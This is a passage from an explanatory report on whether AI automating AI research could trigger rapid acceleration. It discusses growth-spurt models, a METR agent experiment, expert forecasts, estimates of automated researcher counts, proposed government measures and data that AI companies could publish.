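The calibration describes AI's capability with one number, but the loop depends only on abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become very good at optimising code and raising benchmark scores without improving as quickly at work that depends on scarce data or is hard to check.

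Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 0.2 per cent for each one per cent rise in efficiency. If broad capabilities keep responding to better algorithms as strongly as before, their growth accelerates too. But if each one per cent rise in efficiency weakens that response by more than 0.2 per cent, growth in broad capabilities slows even while algorithmic progress accelerates.

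Narrow acceleration could still have large effects, since it would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as software development and much of mathematics. It could also become broad if, say, a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. The ECI may not show whether acceleration is narrow or broad, because it is made up of benchmarks, which tend to favour tasks with checkable answers.

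Acceleration may also be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute that process needs to a tenth, total compute falls to 55 per cent of its old level, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold cut raises the total gain only to 1.98 times, and it can never exceed 2.

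The loop weakens well before efficiency reaches that limit. At first, a one per cent improvement in the process that AI can help with raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the first tenfold gain, the same improvement raises efficiency by only 0.09 per cent. By then, a loop that started with a strength of 1.5 would have a strength below 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely, because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, than with designing new kinds of model.

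A 2026 METR experiment provides some evidence for this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, the same task as in the competition that Cunningham and Shetty studied. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each one per cent speed-up, and its returns declined much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but if they are typical, they support Cunningham and Shetty's view that AI's reach limits progress more than the supply of AI labour does.

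### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions, how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in a two-year period ending by the start of 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median probability was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

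The participants also said how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed people on open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

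METR regards these results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and some estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts also aren't probabilities of a software intelligence explosion, because hardware growth counts towards the forecast outcome and a constant threefold speed-up would be enough to meet it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues express more concern in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), arguing that governments should urgently prepare for one. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their view is not independent evidence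 about the strength of the feedback loop.

They do separately estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run under full automation. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do what one researcher does in a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems, and that OpenAI would use none of its capacity to serve customers.

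They also calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months.

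This result depends on an unusually high λ, since duplicated work usually keeps λ below one. With the same r and Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, the pace would take about three years to rise tenfold. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If labour's exponent were one-third, r would fall to about 0.46 and progress would slow. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore shortages of compute and data, and that the evidence on compute is mixed.

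They base their case for preparing on the size of the risks as well as these estimates. If an explosion began, governments might have too little time to design a response. They suggest governments consider requiring independent tests before companies use new systems internally, limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and planning how to pause particular research in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

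### Data that companies could publish

AI companies already hold much of the information needed to improve the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could collect and feasibly publish. The table groups the main items by the number they would help estimate.

| Number to estimate | Useful data |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of software efficiency, for r | Training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training |
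| Growth of research effort, for r | Number of researchers and engineers by seniority; total research spending, adjusted for changes in prices |
| Contribution of each input to research effort | Spending over time on staff, experiments and running AI workers |
| Effect of capability on research effort, e | Controlled trials with successive models; share of technical advances made by AI; AI's performance on real training problems |
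| Effect of algorithms on capability, s | Gains in efficiency at several sizes of training run |

Data on spending would be especially useful because spending affects both r and e. A few annual figures would show whether the share of research budgets spent on AI workers is closer to 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of measures, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than staff. They argue that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, but several together can offset one another's weaknesses. Companies could give commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments could publish industry-wide totals. METR recommends that companies also survey managers, who may judge the value of AI to their teams more accurately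 than individual staff judge their own gains.

Some of this reporting has begun. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now publish measures of staff productivity and of AI's role in research. OpenAI also reports how quickly it runs experiments, and how often AI succeeds or needs human help on tasks of different lengths. The paper calls these figures welcome but argues that none measures how well staff understand the research that AI does for them.
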